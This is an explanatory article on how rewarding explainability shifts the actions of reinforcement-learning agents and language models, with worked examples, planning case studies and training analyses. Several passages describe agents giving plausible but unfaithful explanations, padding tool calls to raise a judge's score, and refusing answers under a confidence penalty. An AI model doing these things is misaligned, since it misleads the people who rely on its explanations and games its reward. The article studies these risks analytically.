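# How rewarding explainability changes which actions a trained agent selects

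## What does it mean to reward an agent for being explainable?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and over many attempts shifts toward the actions that earn the largest total reward. Usually the reward measures only how well the task went. Some designers also reward the agent for behaving in a way that people can follow, predict or check, and any part of the reward given for this is an *explanation bonus*. The bonus may improve how the agent explains its actions, but it may also change the actions themselves. An *action shift* occurs when the agent selects a different action or answer because of the bonus.

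In an example from robot planning, *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) shows a robot on a grid that has to reach a goal cell and cannot move backwards. Observers would expect it to take the straight route to the goal. But the robot's arm sticks out and might hit the wall on that route, so a roundabout path suits it better. An observer who has not thought about the arm sees no reason for the detour. Both routes reach the goal, but the better one is harder to justify, so a reward for looking sensible gives the robot less reward for taking it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book on planning around what people expect, uses the same picture.

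### States, rewards and values

The standard formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes it in four parts: a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that gives a number for taking an action in a state. The agent's *policy*, usually a trained neural network, is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. A policy may name one action per state or give each action a probability. The agent's *return* is the sum of the rewards it collects, and training searches for a policy with the highest possible expected return.

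V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s, whatever the policy would have picked, and follows the policy afterwards. Suppose the grid robot gains 10 for reaching the goal, loses 1 for every step, and loses 12 for hitting the wall. If the straight route has four steps and a one-in-four chance of a collision, its expected return is 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. A six-step detour with no risk of collision has a return of 10 − 6 = 4. At the starting cell, Q is therefore 3 for setting off straight and 4 for setting off on the detour. A policy that picks the action with the higher Q takes the detour, so V at the start is 4 under that policy.

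Agents rarely have such numbers in advance. In Q-learning, a common algorithm, the agent starts from rough guesses and corrects them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the next state, α the size of the correction and γ a discount on later rewards. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. An explanation bonus is included in r. Li, in *The Legibility Methods in Agent Systems* (2026), reviews several systems in which the designers combine the task reward with a bonus for making the agent's intentions clear. Because the formula passes the value of the next state back to the present one, a bonus at the end of a route also raises Q for its first step. If the bonus is larger than the gap between two Q-values (1 for the robot), the agent's choice can change.

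### Five things that designers pay for

"Explainable" covers at least five different targets in this research. They differ in who judges the agent and in what the judge looks at.

In robotics, a *legible action* is one from which an observer can infer the agent's goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) formalized the idea mathematically, and *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) developed it further. For example, when a robot hand reaches straight for the right-hand one of two objects that are close together, an observer cannot tell for much of the way which it will grasp. The observer could tell almost at once if the hand swung out to the right first.

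Nobody has to watch the hand for the robot to collect the bonus. The judge is a model of a person, and it works by Bayes' rule: the probability of a goal, given the motion so far, is proportional to the probability of that motion given the goal, times the prior probability of the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect a robot to be efficient, so in their model a path becomes exponentially less probable as its cost grows. The usual score, which appears for example in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), is a weighted average over the whole motion:

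legibility = ∫ P(true goal | motion up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger at early moments. For reinforcement learning agents, Li lists several ways to turn the same idea into a reward. One uses half the sum of the absolute differences between the modelled observer's beliefs and the truth. When the truth is a single goal, this distance equals one minus the probability the observer assigns to that goal.

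An *explicable action* is one that matches what the observer expected the agent to do. The observer already knows the goal, or thinks so, and judges whether the route looks right. Sreedharan and colleagues give a plan a higher score the closer it is to the nearest plan that the person would have expected. The score again comes from a model of a person, applied to the agent's behaviour, but this model is harder to build. For a moving hand, one can assume that people expect short paths. Expectations for a task with many steps vary a good deal, and Chakraborti and colleagues point to projects that had to learn them from people's feedback on the agent's plans.

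An action can be explicable without revealing its goal. In the reaching example, the straight reach is explicable but ambiguous, while the wide swing reveals the goal but looks odd. The word *predictable* has no settled meaning in this literature. Dragan and Srinivasa use it for motion that matches expectation, as does *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026). Sreedharan and colleagues use it for a plan already under way that has few possible endings.

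When the agent is a language model, the judge reads text. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a *prover*, the model that produces an answer with its justification, against a *verifier*, a smaller model that judges it and stands in for people, whose time is scarcer. Their goal was *checkability*, which means that a weaker judge accepts the agent's correct answers and cannot be fooled into accepting wrong ones. Their definition also requires correctness, so a perfectly checkable prover has to be right on every problem. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, drop that requirement, since a model can be wrong on some problems and still give sound, checkable proofs on others. In Kirchner and colleagues' setup, the verifier scores the whole written solution, including the final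 answer, which the prover chooses, so rewarding convincing text can also affect which answer the prover gives.

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model stand in for the user and grade only this text, from 0 to 4, on two scales. They define legibility as whether a person could follow the text. Gibberish scores 0, as does text in a language other than the user's. Coverage is whether the text contains every step the user would need to reach the same output. Neither scale measures how good the reasoning is, so a confused chain of thought full of wrong turns can still score 4 for legibility. Emmons and colleagues built the scales for measurement, not as a training reward, but the rubric gives a fair idea of what a reward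 for readable reasoning would favor.

The remaining target is the *simulatability* of the policy as a whole, which is how easily a person can work out by hand what it will do in a given situation. Designers pursue it by replacing the neural network with something a person can read, such as a list of rules, an equation, a short program, or a decision tree, which is a branching series of simple tests that ends in an action. Ringer and Tokic (2026) point out in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that the policy must also be compact. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites Lipton's observation that a deep tree can be harder to read than a small neural network. Simulatability can be scored without human judges by counting a policy's branches, or by measuring how long it takes to compute an action and how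 much memory it uses. The 2025 paper measures time and memory because user studies are expensive.

### Clear and false, faithful and unreadable

None of these judges establishes that an explanation is true. A *faithful explanation* reports what actually produced the action. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper gives the example of a model with an added component that writes explanations. Developers train the component on explanations that people wrote, so it learns to write similar ones, but nothing in the training ties its text to the computation behind the decision. If the grid robot had such a component, it might give a clear but false reason, such as that it took the long way round because the floor was wet.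 Unfaithful explanations can cause serious harm. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a clinical system's unfaithful explanation without checking it and chooses the wrong treatment.

An explanation can also be almost perfectly faithful but unreadable, such as a printout of every number a neural network computed on the way to an action. Similarly, a chain of thought in a language the user doesn't know can get full marks for coverage and zero for legibility on the scales of Emmons and colleagues.

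Faithfulness is much the harder of the two properties to test. Emmons and colleagues set it aside because nobody can interpret a model's internal computation well enough to measure it directly. It is easier to establish whether a chain of thought helps somebody watching for misbehaviour, but that is a separate matter, which is the central claim of the position paper *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026). A monitor may catch a model cheating by reading its reasoning even when nobody has verified that the reasoning drove the model's behaviour. Kim and Lee use "faithful" more narrowly, to describe a translator, a model that rewrites another model's solution in checkable form. They mean only that the translator keeps the original answer.

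### Legibility, explainability and the "legibility tax"

Kirchner and colleagues draw a related line between legibility and explainability. Legibility, as they use it, concerns the answer: can a reader verify that it is correct, whatever route the model took to it? Explainability concerns the model: how did it reach the answer, right or wrong? Either can exist without the other. Suppose a model states that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Anyone can multiply the two numbers and confirm it, and will learn nothing about how the model found them. Suppose instead that the model truthfully reports a guess. That is a complete account of the process, and it leaves the reader with an answer that nobody has checked. (Emmons and colleagues in fact give full marks for coverage to a chain of thought that openly states a random guess on a multiple-choice question.)

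Kirchner and colleagues hold that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. This seems right for mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it. It helps less with a question like why a robot took a detour, which is about the robot itself. They also concede that some judgements are hard to support with a written argument. For example, people recognise faces easily but can hardly say how.

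The phrase *legibility tax* comes from the same work. It means the task performance that a model loses when developers train it to be legible or checkable as well as correct. Kim and Lee credit the term to Kirchner and colleagues, who include Jan Leike and cite his 2022 blog post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The post does not use the phrase, but it discusses alignment taxes, the added burdens of making an AI system do what people intend. The closest of these is the "performance tax", the drop in a model's score on some capability when it is aligned. Leike also suggests measuring the loss in computing power. If the aligned model always has to make two attempts and keep the better one to match the old score, the tax is 100%. Wiktionary traces *alignment tax* to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

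### What a bonus can do

Suppose the designers of the grid robot start rewarding it for being explainable. Training can then have three results. The robot may keep taking the detour and explain it better, by telling the observer about the arm. Sreedharan and colleagues treat this as repairing the observer's picture of the robot, in which the plan stays fixed and the message changes what the observer expects. The robot may instead go straight and risk hitting the wall, which is an action shift. Or it may keep taking the detour and give whatever explanation the judge rewards, such as the wet floor, so that the explanation no longer matches the action.

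Which of these can happen depends on what the judge scores. A bonus for legible or explicable movement involves no separate explanation, so an agent can earn more of it only by moving differently. A simulatable policy is similar because it is its own explanation, and making it smaller may or may not change its actions. A model rewarded for readable or convincing text can write better about the same answer, switch to an answer that is easier to defend, or write something agreeable that had no part in producing the answer. A judge who sees only the text may give all of these the same score. They can also occur together, as when the bonus leads the robot to go straight ahead and the robot then reports that the straight route was safer.

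## Why would a bonus for explanations change the action?

The grid robot changes its route when the bonus for looking sensible is worth more than the advantage of the detour. The same comparison applies to any agent whose designers add the two rewards together. Suppose an agent chooses an action and gives an explanation for it. The action a earns a task reward R(a). A judge scores the explanation, and the designers multiply the score by a weight β and add it on. Whichever action the agent takes, it earns the most by giving the explanation that the judge scores highest for that action. Let E(a) be that highest score. The agent then does best with the action that has the largest total:

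R(a) + βE(a)

It should leave action a for action b when b has the larger total, which means that

β [E(b) − E(a)] > R(a) − R(b)

The left side is what the agent gains from a better explanation, and the right side is what it loses on the task. If E is the same for all actions, the left side is zero, so the agent keeps its action and the bonus changes only the explanation.

Designers often combine rewards in a weighted sum. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls this the dominant practical method for training a language model on several rewards at once. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of Kimi k1.5, a language model whose developers added a length-based reward with an explicit weight. In *Improvement and Evaluation of the Policy Legibility in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used the sum R + βL to train an agent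 in a maze, where L is the drop in an observer's uncertainty about which exit the agent is heading for. Some robot planners likewise apply a penalty for explanations when they compare plans.

In a task with many steps, R and E stand for expected totals over the rest of the task, so small bonuses can add up. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that changing the reward by at most δ at every step changes the best achievable Q-values by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 per step can add up to as much as 1.

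### An example with three actions

The following numbers are illustrative. Action A has a task value of 0.90 but is hard to explain, with an explanation score of 0.30. Action B has a task value and an explanation score of 0.80 each. Action C has a task value of 0.60 and an explanation score of 0.95.

Moving from A to B lowers the task score by 0.10 and raises the explanation score by 0.50, so the best choice changes from A to B at β = 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.2. Moving from B to C lowers the task score by 0.20 and raises the explanation score by only 0.15, so the best choice changes from B to C at β = 0.20 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.33. An agent that always takes the action with the largest total would keep choosing A until β reaches 0.2, then stop choosing it entirely.

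Many trained policies change less abruptly because they give every action some probability. Under one common rule, each action's probability is proportional to exp(total ÷ 0.1), where 0.1 is a "temperature" that sets how random the choices are. The table shows the totals, how often this policy picks A, and its average task value.

| β | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Share of A | Average task value |
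|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 71% | 0.864 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.695 | 59% | 0.848 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 46% | 0.829 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.55 | 1% | 0.726 |
| 1.5 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 2.025 | under 1% | 0.688 |

At β = 0.1, A is still the best action, but the policy already picks it less often. Under this rule, the ratio of B's share to A's is exp((B's total − A's total) / 0.1). Raising β from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.05 to B's total relative to A's, which multiplies the ratio by about 1.65. Even a very small bonus has some effect. Xu proves that a reward for randomness, which produces policies of this kind, removes sudden jumps in behavior. However, the policy then sometimes picks worse actions even without an explanation bonus.

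The effect of the weight β depends on how much the explanation scores vary. If a judge gives nearly every explanation a score between 0.5 and 0.6, a weight of 1 can make up for a loss of only 0.1 on the task. If the scores run from 0 to 1, the same weight can make up for a loss of 1.

### What makes a switch more likely

The best actions often earn equal or nearly equal task reward, so a tiny bonus is enough to decide between them. Xu proves that when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make either one strictly better. If ten actions tie and a policy divides its choices evenly among them, such a change can move 90% of the probability onto one action. Ties are common in language, where many wordings and lines of reasoning lead to the same correct answer. A penalty on length breaks such ties in favor of the shortest answers.

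The judge's preferences also matter, but only if they favor some actions over others. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five language models with two human annotators on 30 pairs of responses. The annotators preferred the response with markdown formatting (such as headings and bullet points) 57% of the time, and four of the models preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The human figure is rough because there were only two annotators, one of whom was the paper's first author. An agent can add bullet points to the explanation of any action, so this bias raises every E by a similar amount and mostly changes how the agent writes its explanations. The same is true of language models' tendency to favor text written by language models, the subject of *AI-AI Bias* (2024).

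Other biases do depend on the action. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists two such biases, one toward answers that cite authorities and one toward answers that seem to have majority support. Suppose a medical system must choose between a standard treatment and an unusual one that suits a particular patient better. It can cite guidelines for the standard treatment and point out that most doctors would do the same. It has no such support for the unusual one, so a judge with these biases will score the unusual treatment lower however well the system writes.

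A judge may also lack the information that makes an action sensible. For the grid robot, the detour is worth 4 and the straight route 3. Suppose a judge who knows nothing about the robot's arm scores the straight route 0.9 and the detour 0.2. The robot then does better by going straight if β exceeds 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. If the robot can tell the judge about the arm and the judge believes it, the detour's score might rise to 0.8, and going straight would be better only if β exceeded 10. But the judge may be unable to check a sensor reading or follow a long calculation, and actions that rest on such reasons keep a low score even when the agent is right.

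Liu and colleagues' bonus is limited because they calculate the observer's uncertainty from the observer's own beliefs about how the world works and how the agent behaves. In their experiments, the observer expects the agent to act like one trained with ordinary Q-learning. If the agent takes an odd turn because of something the observer doesn't know about, the bonus counts the turn only as evidence about the agent's goal.

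### When does a switch cost anything?

A switch between two actions with the same task value costs nothing. In the three-action example, a switch from A to B costs 0.10, and a switch from B to C costs another 0.20. (When explanation scores run from 0 to 1, the loss from any one switch cannot exceed β.)

However, two actions can have the same measured reward without being equally good. Xu treats the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part, and shows that a policy can be optimal for the training reward but not for the true one. For example, two programs may pass the same tests although only one of them handles a rare input that the tests leave out. If the fragile program is easier to explain because it is shorter, even a very small bonus will make the agent choose it, with no drop in test results. The bonus can also favor the sounder program, if that one is easier to explain,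 and the training reward alone can't show which of the two has happened.

### A bonus that can favor wrong answers

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give an answer and a number between 0 and 1 for its confidence. The number is a minimal kind of explanation, since the reader can use it to judge how far to rely on the answer. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and that 1 or 0. This penalty is called the Brier score. For example, a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 received a penalty of 0.81.

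The switching condition implies that the model can't gain by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, even though this avoids the penalty entirely. Suppose the model's best answer has a probability p of being correct. The best confidence to state is then p, and the expected penalty is p(1 − p). A deliberately wrong answer avoids that penalty but loses p in expected task reward, which is always more. The expected total for the honest answer is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the answer most likely to be correct has the highest expected total, as Damani and colleagues prove.

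This result depends on the penalty's weight. If the penalty counted twice as much as correctness, the expected total would be p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and one half. A deliberately wrong answer, with a total of 0, would then score higher than an honest attempt with less than a 50% chance of being right.

The result also depends on how the designers score confidence. Another standard method, the logarithmic score, penalizes confident mistakes without limit. Under this score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected penalty of about 0.69, more than its expected reward of 0.5 for correctness. With equal weights, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher on average whenever the model's best answer is less than about 65% likely to be correct.

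Experiments support both calculations. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several texts, Damani and colleagues' model trained with the Brier score answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for a model trained on correctness alone. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) tried the logarithmic score in the same kind of sum on mathematics problems. Training frequently ended with a model that stated an extremely low confidence and refused to answer, which is the kind of action shift the condition predicts.

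### The exception: potential-based shaping

One type of added reward never changes which policies are best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. Suppose the designers assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

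F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For instance, Φ could be higher for states closer to the goal. The agent then gets a positive bonus when it approaches the goal and a negative one when it moves away. A bonus given only for approaching the goal could lead an agent to travel in circles to collect it repeatedly, but with the potential-based form and no discount, the bonuses over a full circle add up to zero.

The reason is that the terms cancel. The agent receives γΦ(s′) on entering a state, and at the next step it pays back the same amount, after discounting. Over N steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

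total shaping reward = γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential is zero when the task ends, the total extra reward is −Φ(first state). This is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which policy is best. The extra reward can still speed up learning, because the agent finds out early whether a step was in a useful direction.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may lead to worse policies unless the designers can assume more about the task. Such a bonus can still leave the action unchanged in a particular task. In the three-action example, A remained the best choice with a weight of 0.1.

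Most explanation bonuses do not have the potential-based form. A judge scores an explanation, and no later reward cancels the score. The bonus of Liu and colleagues comes close. It gives the agent H − H′, where H is the observer's uncertainty before a step and H′ is the uncertainty after it. Potential-based shaping with Φ = −H would give H − γH′ instead. Compared with shaping, the agent loses (1 − γ)H′ at each step while the observer remains unsure, so it has a reason to reveal its goal early. With a discount of 0.95, for example, a drop in uncertainty that earns a bonus of 1 before discounting is worth about 0.70 at step 8 and 0.60 at step 11.

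The agent in the maze took a different path when it learned with the bonus, and it revealed its goal earlier. The modelled observer recognized the right exit at step 8. Without the bonus, the observer was likely to expect the wrong exit around steps 7 to 9 and recognized the right one only at step 11.

Researchers have found ways to convert other bonuses to a potential-based form. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) does this for rewards that encourage an agent to explore. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such rewards can make an agent favor novelty over finishing the task if they are not corrected. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the idea behind the conversion is to subtract, at the last step of the task, all the bonus the agent has collected.

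The same conversion would stop an explanation bonus from changing the best action, but it would also defeat the bonus's purpose, because a legible route would earn no more in total than an illegible one. For a language model, each word it writes is an action, so a clear explanation would earn no more than a muddled one that led to the same answer. Designers who want the bonus to have a lasting effect on movement or text therefore need one that can change the best action. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics relied on simpler bonuses that can change the best policy.

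### Shifts that come from the training process

The switching condition describes the best policy, but training reaches a policy through many small updates. The bonus can change the agent's actions during training even if it leaves the best action unchanged.

The bonus can change the action because an agent in training earns the score of the explanation it currently writes, while E(a) is the score of the best available explanation. Suppose actions A and B from the earlier example could both have explanations that score 0.80, but the agent has so far learned to explain only B well, and its explanations of A score 0.30. With β = 0.3, A currently earns 0.99 and B earns 1.04, so training favors B. If the agent could explain both well, A would earn 1.14 and B would still earn 1.04. But as the agent chooses A less often, it gets less practice at explaining A and may never discover that A could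 earn more.

Another cause is the way that training assigns credit. Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer receives a single number, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training then makes every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the reward includes a score for the explanation, that score also affects the probability of the tokens that state the action.

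*SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that look up information with software tools and then summarize it for the user. In one example, a customer asks where an order is. The model requests the order's history instead of its status, but the history happens to contain the answer, so the summary is correct. Rewarding the good summary can then reinforce the wrong request. In another example, the model looks up the right refund policy but misreports it, so training can discourage a correct lookup.

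If the quality of the summary is unrelated to the choice of tool, these errors should roughly cancel over many answers. But each update uses only a small group of answers, 16 in this case, so the errors can still add noise that slows training or sends it off course. When Zhan and colleagues let the summary's reward affect only the summary, and the tool reward only the tool requests, a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 31.9% to 41.0% on τ²-Bench, a test of customer service tasks. A 3-billion-parameter model gained only about 1 percentage point. The comparison also changed how the rewards were scaled, so separating the rewards may not account for all of the improvement.

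They also found signs of a more systematic shift. In the training runs they plotted, the models with shared credit ended up making slightly more tool requests without succeeding more often. They interpret this as the models padding their work in ways that raised the summary score.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation creates a further problem. On questions that the model always gets right, a bonus meant to be small has as much effect as a large one. Suppose four correct answers to a question earn equal task rewards, and their explanations score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The differences in total reward are proportional to β, but so is the standard deviation, and β cancels. The advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 whether β is 0.01 or 1. Pavlenko and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out the division, as some other versions of GRPO do.

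Separating the credit does not separate the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the neural network. The same weights usually produce both the action and the explanation, so training the explanation can alter the action. For a small update, the change in the log-probability of an action is roughly

step size × (gradient for the action · gradient from the explanation reward)

A gradient is the direction to move the weights to increase some quantity. The dot product of two gradients is positive when their directions agree, negative when they oppose, and zero when they are at right angles. If a change to the weights that improves the explanation also makes action B more likely, training will push the agent toward B even though nobody rewarded it for choosing B.

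How much this matters in practice is uncertain. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) compared the gradients from a model's reasoning with those from its use of a search tool and found them nearly at right angles. Li, Yi and colleagues argue that training a single set of weights on both therefore produces a compromise that suits neither skill. When they gave each skill its own small set of additional weights, the average share of exactly correct answers across seven question-answering tests rose from 33.6% to 39.9%. A single set of additional weights of the same total size performed about the same as ordinary training, so the gain did not come from having more weights.

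Gradients at right angles do not explain the loss on their own, since by the formula above a small step along one should leave the other skill almost unchanged. Zhan and colleagues also found gradients nearly at right angles, and attribute the problem to mixed credit. Li and colleagues trained both skills on the same reward for correct answers, with no explanation bonus. Their experiment shows that sharing weights can hurt performance, but not that a reward for explanations would shift the actions in any particular direction.

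The confidence experiments compare separate and shared credit more directly. With the Brier score, which does not change which answer is best, Pavlenko and colleagues found that separating the credit made little difference to accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 75.1% with separate credit and 75.0% with shared credit, and one with 3 billion scored 67.9% and 68.7%. With the logarithmic score, shared credit often led to refusals, while the larger model with separate credit reached 76.7% after longer training. In this case, the choice of bonus mattered much more than any side effect of training the answer and the confidence report together.

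## What do planners and robots give up to be understood?

An action shift is easiest to see in a planner or a robot, because researchers can compare its route with the most efficient one, count the extra steps, and ask people whether the change helped them. Some of these systems plan from a complete description of the task and others learn by trial and error, but their designers face the same trade-off between efficiency and clarity.

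### The price of a legible movement

Dragan and colleagues' 2013 account of legible movement assumes an observer who expects efficiency. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I’m doing*, give the formula for how probable this observer finds a partial movement if the goal is g:

P(movement so far | g) = exp(−waste)

waste = cost so far + lowest cost from here to g − lowest cost from the start to g

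Suppose a robot hand is reaching for the right-hand one of two cups (the numbers are illustrative). If it goes straight, then partway there it has wasted no effort if its goal is the right-hand cup, and 0.2 if its goal is the left-hand one. An observer who initially thought both cups equally likely gives the right-hand cup a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55%. If the hand swings out to the right instead, it might waste 0.3 if its goal is the right-hand cup but 1.5 if its goal is the left-hand one, which raises the probability of the right-hand cup to 77%. The robot wastes 0.3 to make its goal clearer.

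The cost of the movement so far is the same for both cups, so it cancels when the observer compares them. The observer's belief therefore depends only on where the hand is now, not on how long a route it took. Because the legibility score doesn't penalize detours, designers have to add a penalty, either by weighing the score against the cost of the movement or by limiting that cost.

Moving predictably usually sacrifices less efficiency, because an efficient robot already moves as the observer expects. The exception is a robot whose efficiency depends on factors the observer doesn't know about, like the grid robot.

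Faria and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Dragan and others in which people and a robot filled orders together in a mock coffee shop. People found it easier and more efficient to work with the robot when it moved legibly than when it moved efficiently. In an earlier study of their own, Faria and colleagues had a robot serve water to groups of three people who didn't know the order of service. When the robot moved efficiently, people sometimes got in each other's way because they couldn't tell whom it was about to serve. But the legible movements misled some people, because from where they sat the robot seemed to be reaching toward somebody else. The researchers later designed movements that accounted for every viewpoint.

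### Staying close to the expected plan

A task with many steps has no straight line for people to expect. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, defined an explicable plan for such tasks as the one with the smallest sum

cost of the plan + distance from the expected plan

They built a model of what people expect and combined three measures of how far a plan is from the expected one. The simplest compares the sets of actions. If two plans share three actions and contain five distinct actions in total, the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. This measure ignores order, which can matter a lot. A self-driving car that changes lanes and then signals performs the same actions as one that signals first, but only the second makes sense to other drivers. The second measure compares the situations the plans pass through, and the third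 compares how each action makes the next one possible.

People then watched plans and marked each action as explicable or not. A plan's score was the share of its actions marked explicable. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict these scores from the three distances, and used its predictions to guide the planner.

In 13 test problems with a simulated car, the explicable plan had a higher cost than the lowest-cost plan in seven and the same cost in the other six. Ten people gave the explicable plan a higher average score in all 13. In the six ties, the car became easier to understand without any increase in plan cost, although a planner that considered only cost could have picked either plan. The increases in the other seven are for the clearest behavior and may not be typical, because the researchers set a generous limit on cost so that the search would find the most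 explicable plans.

Another test used a delivery robot that carries drinks and electronic devices on a tray. The lowest-cost plan is to take both together. People expect a careful robot to carry them separately, so the explicable plan needs extra trips, and it had a higher cost in all eight test problems. The nine people who judged the plans gave the explicable ones higher scores. However, a cup on the tray may tip over and soak the device, so the model of people's expectations assigned a higher cost to carrying the two together. If the robot's own costs understate this risk, then some of the extra cost goes toward preventing spills as well as making the robot easier to understand.

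### To explain or to comply

A robot that can send messages can instead keep its plan and correct the observer's understanding of the task. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) presents MEGA, a planner that decides in a single calculation how closely to follow the observer's expectations and how much to explain.

MEGA uses two models of the task, the robot's own and the one that the person believes to be the robot's. Each model contains the starting situation, the goal, and the possible actions, with what each action requires, changes and costs. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model, such as "this corridor is blocked", and its length is the number of corrections. The robot must be able to carry out the plan, and the plan must be the cheapest one in the person's model after the corrections. Among all such pairs of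 plan and explanation, MEGA picks the one with the smallest

|explanation| + α · |extra plan cost|

The extra cost is the plan's cost minus the cost of the robot's lowest-cost plan. Here the weight α multiplies this loss on the task, so a small α has the same effect as a large weight β on an explanation bonus.

The search goes through possible versions of the person's model:

1. It starts with the person's model as it is and no explanation, finds the cheapest plan in that model, and works out what the plan would cost the robot.
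2. It corrects one item to match the robot's model, finds the cheapest plan again, and compares the new total with the best so far.
3. It continues with further corrections, trying shorter explanations first, until the cheapest plan in the corrected model is also the cheapest for the robot.
4. It returns the plan and explanation with the lowest total.

With α = 0, extra plan cost counts for nothing, so MEGA picks the plan that needs the shortest explanation, however expensive the plan is. Some explanation may still be necessary, because the plan that the person expects may be impossible. With a large α, MEGA picks the robot's cheapest plan and the shortest explanation that justifies it. Chakraborti and colleagues show that α is large enough when it equals the number of differences between the two models. No explanation can be longer than that, so a shorter message can't make up for a worse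 plan. (This assumes that a worse plan costs at least 1 more.)

One test case has a Mars rover that has been upgraded to carry several samples at once. A Martian who has watched the old rover believes it must send soil and rock data before it takes a picture. To photograph a target, the upgraded rover only has to drive to a viewpoint and use its camera. With α = 0, it first collects a soil sample, transmits the data, empties its store, collects a rock sample and transmits that data too. None of these five actions helps it take the photograph, and it performs them only because the Martian expects them.

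The researchers also ran MEGA on a real robot that had to take a picture inside a collapsed building. Its supervisor had a map from before the collapse, and rubble now blocked the path the supervisor expected. With a low α, the robot cleared rubble from another corridor to take the path closest to the expected one, and reported one correction to the map. With a high α, it avoided clearing rubble by going through gaps that fallen walls had opened, but had to report three corrections. If clearing the rubble added 4 to the cost of the plan, the number of corrections plus α times the added cost would be 1 + 4α with clearing and 3 without, and the robot would switch at α = 0.5.

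The table's first three columns give averages from a user study with maps of this kind. The last column shows which plan MEGA would choose for a single map with exactly these values.

| Plan | Explanation length | Plan cost | MEGA's choice when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 | above 0.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | between about 0.13 and 0.5 |
| Explicable | none | 16 | below about 0.13 |

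Avoiding the first 1.5 corrections raised the average plan cost by 3, or 2 per correction. Avoiding the last one raised it by another 7.5. On these figures, a robot can shorten its explanations with a fairly small increase in plan cost, but eliminating them nearly triples the cost. The averages come from different sets of cases (124 for the lowest-cost plans, 25 for the balanced ones and 40 for the explicable ones), and some maps had no balanced plan or no explicable one, so the differences between rows are only a rough guide to how much plan cost would rise on any one map.

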